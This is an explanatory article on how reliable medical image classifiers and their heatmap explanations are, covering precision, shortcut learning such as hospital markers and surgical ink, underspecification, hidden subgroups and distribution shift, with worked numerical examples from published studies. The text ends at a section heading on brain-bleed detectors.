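# How reliable are explanations of medical image classifiers, and what happens when people act on them?

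## What does a medical image classifier produce, and what counts as an explanation of it?

A medical image classifier is a model that takes an image, such as a chest X-ray, a CT scan or a photograph of a mole, and gives a score for each finding or diagnosis on its list. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which apply many layers of simple arithmetic to the image. Training on images with known diagnoses sets the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, called weights. Hospitals use such software to help read mammograms, find lung nodules and pick out brain scans that show bleeding.

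A network of this kind gives a score without reasons, and reading all of its weights would not tell a doctor how it reached that score. Researchers have therefore developed methods for explaining the score, most often with a heatmap, a colour overlay that marks the regions of the image that most influenced the result. This field is called explainable AI. Doctors, developers and regulators hope that explanations will show whether a classifier reaches its answers on medically sound grounds. How far they can do so is disputed, and depends a good deal on what the classifier outputs.

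### From pixels to a flag

Suppose a patient comes to an emergency department with chest pain and has a chest X-ray. One thing the doctor wants to rule out is a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, in which air has got between the lung and the chest wall and the lung has shrunk away from the ribs. A computer represents the X-ray as a grid of brightness values, one per pixel. The software resizes the grid to fixed dimensions and puts the values on a standard scale. These steps are automatic, but they affect what reaches the model and therefore what an explanation highlights, as Durak and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*. The grid then passes through the layers of the network, which produces a score for each finding.

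The Istanbul company HeviAI trained its product hChestXR on more than 300,000 chest X-rays. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* (Basar, Seker and colleagues, 2026) describes the product's output as seven separate yes-or-no results, including collapsed lung, fluid around the lung, fracture and nodule, so one X-ray can have several findings. The manufacturer set the threshold at 0.50. A score that reaches it becomes a flag, which means the classifier reports the finding as present, whether or not it is. The software draws a box around the suspicious area and sends the marked image to the hospital's picture archive.

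Much of a classifier's score range can be hidden from those who see its output. In *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence*, Damar and Yaman (2026) studied the same product in routine emergency use, where it gave scores from 1 to 100 and flagged those above 50. They had no access to scores of 50 or below, so they could not tell a near miss at 49 from a clear negative at 2.

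### How often a flag is right

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. Both group patients by their true condition, which a doctor looking at a flag doesn't yet know. The doctor needs the precision, often called the positive predictive value in medical papers, which is the share of flags that are correct.

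Suppose a hospital runs 1,000 chest X-rays through a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 50 of the patients have a collapsed lung.

| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| No flag | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The precision is 45/140, or 32%. About two flags in three are false, from a classifier that scores 90% on both of the familiar measures. There is no trick in this. Ten per cent of 950 healthy people is simply more than ninety per cent of 50 ill ones. With *p* for the share of patients who have the disease, the general formula is

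precision = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)).

If *p* is one half, the same classifier has a precision of 90%. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025) point out in *ESR Essentials* that studies submitted for regulatory approval commonly have about 50% ill patients, mainly to keep the studies to a manageable size. Precision from such a study is a poor guide to precision in an ordinary ward. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is an even worse measure for a rare disease. When 5% of patients are ill, this classifier's accuracy is 90%, but a program that never flagged anybody would get 95%.

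The same pattern appears in real data. Basar and colleagues studied 940 patients from four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria who had both an X-ray and a CT scan, and used the CT scan to determine the true findings. Twenty-one had a collapsed lung that was visible on the X-ray. hChestXR correctly flagged 19 of them and wrongly flagged 21 other X-rays. Its sensitivity was therefore 90% and its specificity 98%, but its precision was 48%.

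Damar and Yaman tested the same product on 920 patients, 65 of whom had a collapsed lung. They found almost the same sensitivity, 90.8%, and a specificity of 99.8%. With 59 true flags and 2 false ones, precision was about 97%, much higher than in the four-hospital study. The larger share of ill patients explains part of the improvement, but with the specificity from the four-hospital study, precision in these patients would still have been only about 75%. The rest comes from a specificity two percentage points higher, which means about twenty fewer false flags in a study of this size. Some of that difference may come from how the studies were done. Damar and Yaman included only X-rays taken from back to front, while Basar and colleagues also included front-to-back X-rays, which are common in patients too ill to stand. Basar and colleagues also counted a flag as false if the CT scan showed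 a collapse that their readers thought was invisible on the X-ray.

Raising the threshold gives fewer false flags but more missed patients. To compare classifiers without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. The hospital in the example has 50 ill patients and 950 healthy ones, which makes 47,500 possible pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. An AUROC of 0.95 would mean that the ill patient has the higher score in about 45,000 of those pairs. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on how common the disease is, so it is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't help a doctor judge whether a flagged patient is ill. Klontzas and colleagues warn that a change in AUROC has little direct clinical meaning.

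These numbers also depend on whose images were used in the test. *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)* (Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti, 2024) recommends "internal testing" for a test on a held-out part of the developers' own data, and "external testing" for a test on data from somewhere else, such as another hospital. It discourages the word "validation", because machine-learning researchers use it for a step in tuning a model and doctors may take it to mean that somebody has checked the model against the truth. The study by Basar and colleagues was an external test, and its results varied across the four hospitals. Sensitivity for consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, ranged from 43% at one hospital to 86% at another.

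Precision describes the flags as a group, even when it is measured on exactly the right patients. The doctor in the example has 140 flags and knows that about 95 are false, but not which ones. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography*, a comparison from September 2026, includes a patient with suspected pneumonia whose X-ray was read by one such product. It correctly found broken ribs but also flagged a collapsed lung, which the CT scan showed was not there. A flag alone looks the same whether it is right or wrong. The model's score is only of limited help because, as Durak and colleagues note, a model can give a wrong answer a high score. This is why people want something a doctor can check case by case.

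### The kinds of explanation

Most explanations are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the fact for a model that wasn't designed to be interpretable. The alternative is to build a model so that people can inspect how it reaches a score.

A heatmap colours each pixel or region of an image according to its attribution, a number for how much it contributed to the score. Some methods calculate attributions by tracing the score back through the network, while others cover parts of the image and record how the score changes. Two methods can give different results for the same X-ray. An explanation by similar cases shows the doctor earlier images that resemble the new one by the network's internal measurements, along with their diagnoses. Some models calculate the score itself from the image's resemblance to a set of learned examples, called prototypes.

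A counterfactual image is a copy of the original, altered so that the classifier's decision changes. If the classifier flags a collapsed lung, the counterfactual might show the same chest with the edge of the lung back against the ribs, and comparing the two images would show what the classifier responds to. Explanations by named concepts test whether the classifier's score depends on features that doctors have words for, such as the spiky outline of some lung tumours. Written explanations come from vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Such a model can give a diagnosis and a paragraph supporting it, but Durak and colleagues caution that the paragraph may be a rationalization unrelated to how the model reached the diagnosis.

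Most research uses post-hoc explanations. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging* (Fotopoulos, 2026) reviewed 371 studies published from 2017 to 2024 and found that 305 (82%) used only post-hoc explanations, 21 (6%) used models that were interpretable by design, and the rest combined the two approaches. Among the 305, visual methods such as heatmaps were the most common (163 studies), followed by methods that rank the inputs by importance (111).

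Durak and colleagues call the heatmap the most widely used method in radiology, and some commercial products use it. Lunit INSIGHT CXR, a chest X-ray product, gives a heatmap or a greyscale map and a score from 0 to 100 for each of ten findings, according to *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (2025). The three products for brain haemorrhage in *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (2026) mark their findings with heatmaps or outlined regions. hChestXR uses boxes. It is arguable whether a box is an explanation, because it shows where the supposed finding is but not what about that place raised the score.

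### Auditing a model and checking a decision

People use explanations for two different purposes. One is to audit a model before a hospital relies on it. A developer goes through the explanations for hundreds or thousands of images and looks for a pattern, such as colours that repeatedly fall on a cue that only correlates with the disease. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, says that developers want explanations they can act on, for example by collecting more training images of a group that the model handles badly.

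The other job is to check one decision at the bedside. Lago and colleagues observe that the user here wants to know whether to rely on this output, and can only use it or not. The radiologists interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2026) rated the heatmap and the confidence level as the most essential things for such software to show. One said the heatmap "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw". Another said they would trust software more if it could explain how it got to its answer.

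An explanation could be good for auditing a classifier and nearly useless to a doctor deciding about one patient. Noisy maps can still serve an audit, because a real pattern will show over a thousand images and a developer who suspects something can run further tests. The doctor has one map and perhaps a minute to read it. That map helps only if it looks different when the classifier is wrong. In the worked example, it would have to help the doctor tell the 95 false flags from the 45 true ones. Even a perfectly accurate explanation may fail at this. If a classifier mistakes a fold of skin for the edge of a collapsed lung, an accurate heatmap will light up along the fold, close to where a real collapse would show. The radiologist's remark is about confidence going up, but a useful map would raise confidence in the true flags and lower it in the false ones.

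### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model used, and plausible if it looks right to a human expert. Lago and colleagues, who call faithfulness "fidelity", describe a flawed classifier that tells sick patients from healthy ones by the patient information printed in the background of the image. A heatmap that highlights this text is faithful but implausible, since there is no tumour there. An auditor would want to see this heatmap because it exposes the flaw.

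In the reverse case, the heatmap highlights the tumour but the score came from something else. Durak and colleagues consider this the more worrying of the two cases. Nobody can tell such a map by eye from one that is both plausible and faithful, so a doctor who sees the expected area highlighted takes it as confirmation. For the same reason, they advise against choosing the map that matches one's own reading of the image when two heatmap methods disagree.

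Plausibility and faithfulness need separate measurements. Plausibility can be measured by how much the highlighted region overlaps with the area where experts have marked the disease. Measuring faithfulness requires changing the model or the image, for example by blanking out the hottest region and running the classifier again. If that region mattered as much as the map indicates, the output should change. Lago and colleagues measured both properties for a lesion-detecting network, using 150 synthetic mammograms in which they knew exactly where each lesion was. They compared two heatmap methods, and Ablation CAM scored better than Eigen CAM on both properties. When they blanked out the region that Eigen CAM marked as hottest, the network remained accurate, so it can't have depended much on that region. They concede that the test is imperfect, because altering an image can disrupt a network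 for reasons unrelated to the explanation.

Such tests are still unusual. Of the 371 studies that Fotopoulos reviewed, 193 checked their explanations in some way. Of these, 104 relied on the judgement of experts or users, who can tell whether a map is plausible but not whether it is faithful, and ten used quantitative metrics.

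## How can a classifier be right for the wrong reasons?

A classifier that sorts patients by text printed in the background of an image can still get most of them right. Researchers have found networks responding to other nonmedical cues, such as the metal marker a technician places beside the patient or the ink a surgeon draws on the skin. Such a cue is a shortcut if it correlates with the diagnosis in the training images but is not a sign of the disease. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) gave the phenomenon its usual name. Shortcuts arise from the way training works, without anyone programming them in.

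### What training rewards

In each round of training, the network scores a small batch of images labelled "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". A formula called the loss calculates a single number for how far the scores are from the labels. The training program uses calculus to find whether slightly raising or lowering each weight in the network would reduce that number. It then adjusts all the weights slightly and takes the next batch. After many thousands of rounds, the scores fit the labels well.

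Training strengthens the network's response to any pattern of pixels that helps to predict the label, because using that pattern lowers the loss. The loss does not depend on where in the image the pattern is, or on whether a doctor would accept it as evidence.

Suppose two hospitals have 100 patients each, and 34 patients have pneumonia at hospital A but only one does at hospital B. Cross-entropy, a common loss function, is −ln(*s*) for an ill patient given the score *s* and −ln(1 − *s*) for a healthy one. A network that had learned nothing from the X-rays would do best by giving every patient the average rate, 0.175, for an average loss of 0.46. If X-rays from hospital A have a marker in the corner and the network learns to detect it, the network can give 0.34 to everyone from A and 0.01 to everyone from B. This reduces the average loss by a quarter, to 0.35, without using any information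 about the lungs.

By the usual measures this looks like a fair classifier. If it flags everyone from hospital A, it catches 34 of the 35 ill patients and wrongly flags 66 of the 165 healthy ones, so its sensitivity is 97% and its specificity 60%. For the AUROC, there are 35 × 165 = 5,775 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient:

| Ill patient from | Healthy patient from | Pairs | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
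| A | B | 3,366 | 3,366 (right order) |
| A | A | 2,244 | 1,122 (tie, counts half) |
| B | B | 99 | 49.5 (tie, counts half) |
| B | A | 66 | 0 (wrong order) |

The credits add up to 4,537.5, which is 0.79 of all the pairs. There is no medicine in that 0.79.

A real network can use both the marker and the lungs, and usually nothing restricts it to one. But the marker is easier to learn because it has the same shape in every image, while pneumonia is a cloudiness that varies from patient to patient and can be faint. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* suggests that modern networks tend to discover simple features, and gives the example of a horse detector trained in Spain that relies on green grass and fails in snowy Siberia. Once an easy cue has reduced the loss, there is less loss left to push the weights towards the harder cue.

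### Why a held-out test misses it

Developers normally test a finished classifier on images they held back from training. But if they split the images at random, the training and test sets will contain the same hospitals, with the same markers and similar rates of disease. The rule that uses only the hospital will therefore score about 0.79 on the held-back patients too.

The held-out test is designed to catch a different fault, overfitting, in which a network memorises peculiarities of individual training images. Those peculiarities don't recur in new images, so the test score drops and the developers notice. A shortcut does recur, because it is present throughout images from the same source. A test set ten times larger, from the same two hospitals, would only measure the 0.79 more precisely. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes how this could happen in tuberculosis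 screening if a classifier from a large teaching hospital, where the scanner software stamps a facility code on every image, were used at a clinic whose scanner stamps nothing. Testing on held-out images from the teaching hospital would not reveal the problem, because those images carry the code too.

Tests that mix sources can hide simple mistakes in the same way. Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, studied 460 liver MRI examinations from three scanners. A software error had cropped the liver out of the images in 115 of them. One of their models had an AUROC of 0.726 for cirrhosis on one scanner when its training data included examinations from that scanner, but 0.171, far worse than guessing, when that scanner was left out of training. They found the error by investigating this gap. It was a fault in data preparation, not a shortcut, but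 the mixed test had hidden it because the model could adapt to each scanner's peculiarities.

An external test can expose this problem. At a third hospital, where no X-ray has the marker, the hospital rule would give every patient the same score, so its AUROC would be 0.5. *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, a review, concludes that most machine-learning studies in the field neither report nor test for shortcut learning. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's posture.

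### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The two-hospital example uses rounded rates from the best-known study of the problem, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The share of images labelled as showing pneumonia was 1.2% at NIH, 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.0% in the Indiana network.

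Part of that difference was real. Most Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, used for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Part of it came from the labelling, because the software that read Mount Sinai's written reports counted an image as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than the other two sources used. So a network that recognised Mount Sinai images could predict how they had been labelled as well as how common pneumonia was there.

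Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify which hospital an X-ray came from. On held-out images, it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 from NIH, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. Metal markers showing the patient's left or right side were especially strong clues, but cropping them out wouldn't have stopped the network from recognising the hospital. When the researchers divided 100 NIH images into 49 squares each, an average of about 36 squares per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. The researchers suspected that the network was detecting subtle differences in how the hospitals took, processed and compressed their images.

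For pneumonia itself they trained three classifiers, one on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. These are the AUROCs on images that none of them had trained on:

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai mixed | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

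A developer with access to both hospitals would naturally have published the 0.931. Yet the same classifier scored only 0.733 among NIH patients and 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients, about the same as the classifiers trained on one hospital alone, so training on both had not made it better at telling ill patients from healthy ones within either hospital. The higher score on the mixed test came from comparisons between hospitals. At the study's pneumonia rates, roughly three quarters of the pairs of one ill and one healthy patient in that test match an ill patient from Mount Sinai with a healthy one from NIH, and a classifier can order those correctly by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues found that a rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate reached 0.861.

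A network that can recognise the hospital does not necessarily use that information to predict pneumonia, so they ran another experiment to test whether it does. They assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, each with half its patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The sets differed only in how the patients with pneumonia were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUROC, both hospitals mixed | AUROC, Indiana |
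|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When disease rates were equal across the training hospitals, knowing which hospital an image came from didn't help predict disease, and the classifier did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. The more the rates differed, the better it scored on images from the training hospitals. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital to predict disease, since little else changed between the datasets.

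The evidence that they became worse elsewhere is weaker. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, and the 95% intervals around 0.732 and 0.641 overlap. In the main experiment, the classifier trained on both hospitals had the highest score of the three in Indiana, 0.815, perhaps because it had seen more varied images. The study's best-supported finding is that the shortcut inflated the internal score. An Indiana hospital that bought this classifier because it scored 0.931 would have got much weaker performance than that, though possibly still the best of the three.

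The same problem can occur within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without one error in 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so the department could serve as a clue to the diagnosis. The researchers found out only afterwards, by looking through the images, that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers and that one stored its images with black and white reversed.

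### Ink on moles, beer in knees

Hospitals differ in so many ways that comparisons between them leave some doubt about which cue the classifier used. Photographs of skin allow a cleaner test. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler and colleagues (2019) photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas, drew beside each one with the violet ink surgeons use to mark skin, and photographed them again. They gave both sets of photographs to a classifier trained on more than 120,000 images and approved as a medical device in Europe.

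With ink, the classifier wrongly flagged 58 of the 107 harmless moles as melanoma, up from 17 of the same moles without it. Specificity fell from 84.1% to 45.8%. Sensitivity rose slightly, from 22 of the 23 melanomas to all 23, because the ink raised scores for harmless and dangerous spots alike. For the same reason, the AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, fell only from 0.969 to 0.922 and so didn't reflect most of the loss of specificity.

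The likely cause is that melanomas in the training images had ink beside them more often than harmless moles did. Winkler and colleagues suggest this as a possibility but did not count the markings in the training set. When they cropped the photographs to remove the ink, false alarms dropped to 3 of 107, compared with 17 for uncropped photographs of unmarked skin. Either something outside the mole besides the ink also affected the results, or the classifier does better when the mole fills more of the frame.

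Hill and colleagues (2024), at Dartmouth Health in New Hampshire, chose a task with no medical content. They trained networks on knee X-rays from a large US arthritis study to predict whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans. According to Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability*, the networks reached an AUROC of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. These scores are modest, but they should have been 0.5, the level of chance, if neither the knees nor anything else in the images were related to diet.

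Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* points to differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site to explain how a model predicted beer drinking from knee X-rays. If people near one centre drink less beer than people near another, a model can predict beer drinking by recognising which centre took the X-ray. The patients' bodies may also have contributed. Networks can estimate age, sex and body size from medical images, as *RoentMod* (2025) notes, and all three are plausibly related to what people eat and drink.

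When Hill's team tried to remove the influence of known cues, such as the machine's manufacturer, the networks picked up others they had previously ignored. Hill called this "pernicious", and it is more worrying than the beer result. But a network's ability to learn a cue when that is the only way to lower the loss doesn't prove that it uses the cue when a real sign of disease is available, a caution in the paper that the headlines about beer mostly left out.

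Other known shortcuts include chest drains and the make of an MRI scanner. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) adds that sex, age and race can be unintended predictors. Early COVID-19 classifiers for chest X-rays also relied on shortcuts.

### Do large pretrained models still learn shortcuts?

The networks in these studies were small by today's standards. Developers now often start with a foundation model, a large network already trained on a huge and varied collection of images, and adapt it to a particular diagnosis using relatively few labelled examples. Training on images from many hospitals might teach such a model to ignore which hospital an image came from.

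In pathology, where the images show tissue under a microscope, foundation models have mostly failed so far to ignore differences between hospitals. Laboratories stain tissue differently and use different scanners. A foundation model turns each image into a long list of numbers, and images with similar lists count as neighbours. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025), De Jong and colleagues found that for nine of ten models, an image's neighbours depended more on its hospital than on its type of tissue and cancer. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the hospital of origin could be identified with 93% to 99% accuracy for all but one model.

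Those numbers can contain information about the hospital without that information affecting any diagnosis. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, emphasizes this distinction, and the liver study gives it some support. Every set of image features that Pritha and colleagues tested revealed which scanner had taken the image, but the strength of that signal did not predict how well a model worked on a new scanner.

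For pathology, however, there is also evidence that classifiers use information about which hospital an image came from. When classifiers built on these models got a cancer type wrong, De Jong and colleagues traced the errors to images of other cancers from the same hospital. Kömen and colleagues (2026) extended the work to 20 models and 34 medical centres. They deliberately tied centres to diagnoses in the training data, much as Zech's team had done with pneumonia, and according to the review, errors followed as the technical cues became easier to use. Models trained on more data were generally more robust, but none was fully robust. Correcting both the stain colours and the numbers the models produced did not remove the drop in performance between centres.

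Developers often train chest X-ray models to predict many findings at once from radiologists' reports, and findings that tend to occur together can become shortcuts for predicting one another. Researchers used RoentMod, a program that edits X-rays, to add a single finding to images with no abnormality. *RoentMod* reports that existing models, including foundation models, also gave higher scores for other findings. Because the test changes the image and measures the effect on the score, it shows that the models use the added finding as a cue, not just that the cue is present in the image. However, the editing may change other parts of the image too, which could also affect the scores.

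The evidence on chest drains is thinner. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, examined MedCLIP, a model pretrained on X-rays and medical text. They kept its weights fixed and trained a simple classifier for collapsed lung on top. The classifier's AUROC was slightly higher for patients with a chest drain (0.840) than for those without (0.812). Software had assigned the drain labels for patients without a collapsed lung, and when the researchers checked five images themselves, three marked as having no drain had one. They see signs of shortcuts and ask for caution, which seems right, but this evidence alone is too weak to show that MedCLIP relies heavily on shortcuts.

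### Is a shortcut harmful while it works?

A developer might reply that this doesn't matter at the hospital where the classifier will run. If patients from one ward have pneumonia more often, knowing the ward helps predict the disease, and doctors routinely use that kind of information.

The reply is partly right. Suppose a certain shadow on an X-ray multiplies the odds of pneumonia by ten. At hospital A, where 34% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has an 84% chance of having it. At hospital B, where 1% do, the chance is about 9%. A classifier is therefore right to give the two patients different scores. Forcing it to ignore where an image came from could make it worse, and the 2026 review on adapting foundation models warns that such corrections can suppress legitimate differences along with shortcuts.

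But a doctor at hospital A already knows that the patient is there and wants to know which of the hospital's 100 patients are ill. The hospital rule gives all of them the same score, so its 0.79 drops to 0.5 when patients are compared only within one hospital. A doctor may also count the same fact twice. If the doctor already expects pneumonia because the patient is in intensive care, a high score may look like a second piece of evidence even though it rests largely on the intensive-care scanner.

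The correlation also disappears when the classifier moves to a hospital without the cue, and it can disappear within one hospital that replaces a scanner, changes how it stores images or starts marking every mole with ink before photographing it. In the worst case, it reverses. If hospitals A and B exchanged X-ray machines, markers included, the rule that scored 0.79 would score 0.21. It would now rank most of the ill patients below most of the healthy ones, though the scores it gave patients would look the same as before.

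Some shortcuts can cause harm even if they work at other hospitals. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a drain into the chest, so X-rays showing a collapsed lung often show a drain too. This is true in hospitals everywhere, so a classifier that detects drains could do well in an external test. Zech and colleagues pointed out that in an emergency department, such a classifier might miss the patients who need to be flagged, because people arriving with a collapsed lung don't have a drain yet.

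## Why does a good test score not predict how a classifier will fail?

Even a classifier that relies on no shortcut can fail in ways its developers did not expect. Its test score is an average over one collection of images from one period, so two models with the same score can make different mistakes. A model's mistakes can also change when a different hospital uses it.

### Ten copies of one model

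Training starts from weights that are at least partly random, and a second run from different random numbers ends with about the same test score. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that the resulting models can still behave differently on images unlike those in training. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data.

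Suppose an eye disease has two signs, red spots and pale patches, and every ill patient in the training data shows both. Let *u* and *v* be the strength of each sign in a photograph, from 0 to 1, and let the score be *a* × *u* + *b* × *v*. Any *a* and *b* that add up to 1 give a score of 1 to patients with both signs in full and 0 to patients with neither. All such pairs fit the data equally well, so which one the model learns depends on its random starting weights. Then the clinic buys a camera that blurs small red spots, and *u* drops to 0 in every photograph. A model with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1 now gives ill patients a score of 0.1 and, at a threshold of 0.5, misses all of them. With the weights swapped, the model gives them 0.9 and misses none.

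With underspecification, identically trained copies of a network develop different faults. In the two-hospital example, by contrast, every copy would tend to learn the hospital marker, because using it lowered the loss.

D'Amour and colleagues tested this on a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They trained ten copies that differed only in the random start of the last training stage. The ten AUROCs were close together on the standard test of 3,712 images. They varied more on 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data, and the smaller number of images does not fully explain the difference (p = 0.007).

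The copies also differed in calibration. If a classifier is well calibrated, then about 70% of patients with a score of 0.7, for example, have the disease. Two of the ten copies were calibrated almost identically on the four familiar camera types but very differently on the fifth. At a clinic with that type of camera, the risk of disease indicated by a given score would have depended on random numbers drawn during training.

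A second experiment, which gives weaker evidence, compared how accurately ten copies of a network named skin conditions from photographs of different skin types. For skin type IV, one of the darker types on the usual six-step scale, the copies' accuracy differed by more than chance would suggest (p = 0.03, 798 cases). Chance could explain the differences for the other three types tested. With four comparisons, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about one time in nine, and D'Amour and colleagues call the skin results exploratory.

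### An average can hide a group of patients

Suppose 95% of patients with a disease have a common form and 5% have a rare form. A classifier catches 95% of the common cases and 20% of the rare ones. Of 2,000 ill patients, it catches 1,805 of the 1,900 with the common form and 20 of the 100 with the rare form, so its overall sensitivity is 91%. If it missed every rare case, its sensitivity would still be 90%. A test with only 100 ill patients would include about five rare cases, and people could easily attribute a result of 91% instead of 95% to chance.

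Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues found a severe case of this in a network for detecting collapsed lung (*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, 2019). The network had an AUROC of 0.87 on a public collection of chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, and then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set by whether the patient had a drain. The AUROC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Patients with a drain made up 80% of the cases, so the overall score mostly reflected the network's performance on them. The network did worst on untreated patients, which is the failure Zech and colleagues had warned of.

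A classifier can do poorly on a hidden subgroup even without a shortcut like the drain. The training loss is an average, like the test score, so a group with few images has little influence on the weights. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a hip-fracture network with an AUROC of 0.994, where 1 is perfect. It detected 98.1% of 643 fractures overall, but only 91.1% of the 81 fractures through the neck of the thigh bone and 90.0% of the 38 that were hard to see.

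Poor labels can have the same effect. In a collection of bone X-rays, the original labels marked 92% of images with fractures as abnormal but only 60% of those with worn joints. A network trained on these labels had an AUROC of 0.91 overall but 0.76 for worn joints. The researchers thought this weakness was unlikely to matter much to patients, since worn joints are rarely urgent or unexpected.

### What changes after installation

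A hospital may replace a scanner, update the software that turns raw measurements into images, or start scanning different kinds of patients, while the classifier's weights stay the same. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of change. In covariate shift, the inputs change, for example because the patients are older. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the disease changes, so the same appearance no longer implies the same chance of disease.

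A change in how common a disease is can make a classifier poorly calibrated without changing its AUROC. Suppose a classifier is well calibrated at a hospital where 20% of scanned patients are ill, odds of 1 to 4. A patient with a score of 0.5 has even odds of disease, so the image has raised the odds from 1 to 4 by a factor of four. Doctors then order the scan more freely, and the share of ill patients falls to 5%, odds of 1 to 19. The same image now implies odds of 4 to 19, or a 17% chance of disease, but the software still gives it 0.5. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC are unchanged if the scans of ill and healthy patients look the same as before.

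Scanning habits do change this much. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* cites a 500% rise in head CT examinations at a large Dutch hospital between 2006 and 2020. The share of scanned patients with a brain bleed is unlikely to have stayed the same.

The mix of patients can also change a classifier's sensitivity. Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, ran a commercial brain-bleed detector on emergency scans in Geneva. It caught 94.1% of the bleeds in patients whose doctors suspected a stroke from a blocked vessel, but 80.6% in patients whose doctors mainly suspected a bleed. A change in referrals could therefore shift the detector's overall sensitivity at the hospital by several percentage points, even with the same scanner and software.

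The retina experiment suggests that a clinic switching to the fifth camera type would have seen the two copies' calibration diverge, even though neither model had changed. The experiment simulated a change of equipment using existing images, so it doesn't show how often or how fast such changes happen in working hospitals.

### Changes too small to see

An X-ray resized to 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 brightness values, and a network's score depends on all of them. Changing a single pixel by less than one shade of grey has almost no effect. But if every pixel changes slightly in the direction that raises the score, the 50,000 tiny effects add up and the score crosses the threshold, while the X-ray looks the same to a person. Random noise is less dangerous because most of its effects cancel out.

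Babic and colleagues describe the missing property as algorithmic stability, which means that similar patients should get similar outputs. Formally, there should be a modest constant *L* such that

|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)| ≤ *L* × |*x* − *x′*|

for any two images *x* and *x′*, where *f* is the score and the bars on the right measure the distance between the images. An ordinary test can't check this, because it includes each image in only one version.

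D'Amour and colleagues measured the effect of altering images, though they used everyday photographs and changes anyone could notice. They trained 50 copies of a standard network to name the objects in the photographs. Average accuracy was 75.9% on clean images and 19.7% on heavily pixelated ones. The standard deviation across copies was 0.1 percentage points on clean images and 2.4 on pixelated ones, and a copy's rank on clean images gave little indication of its rank on pixelated ones. A larger network, pretrained on a much bigger collection, scored 86.2% and 55.5%. These results show that clean-image accuracy is a poor guide to stability, but they can't be used to predict how a hospital's X-ray software would respond to a faint change in image compression.

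### Brain-bleed detectors in hospitals

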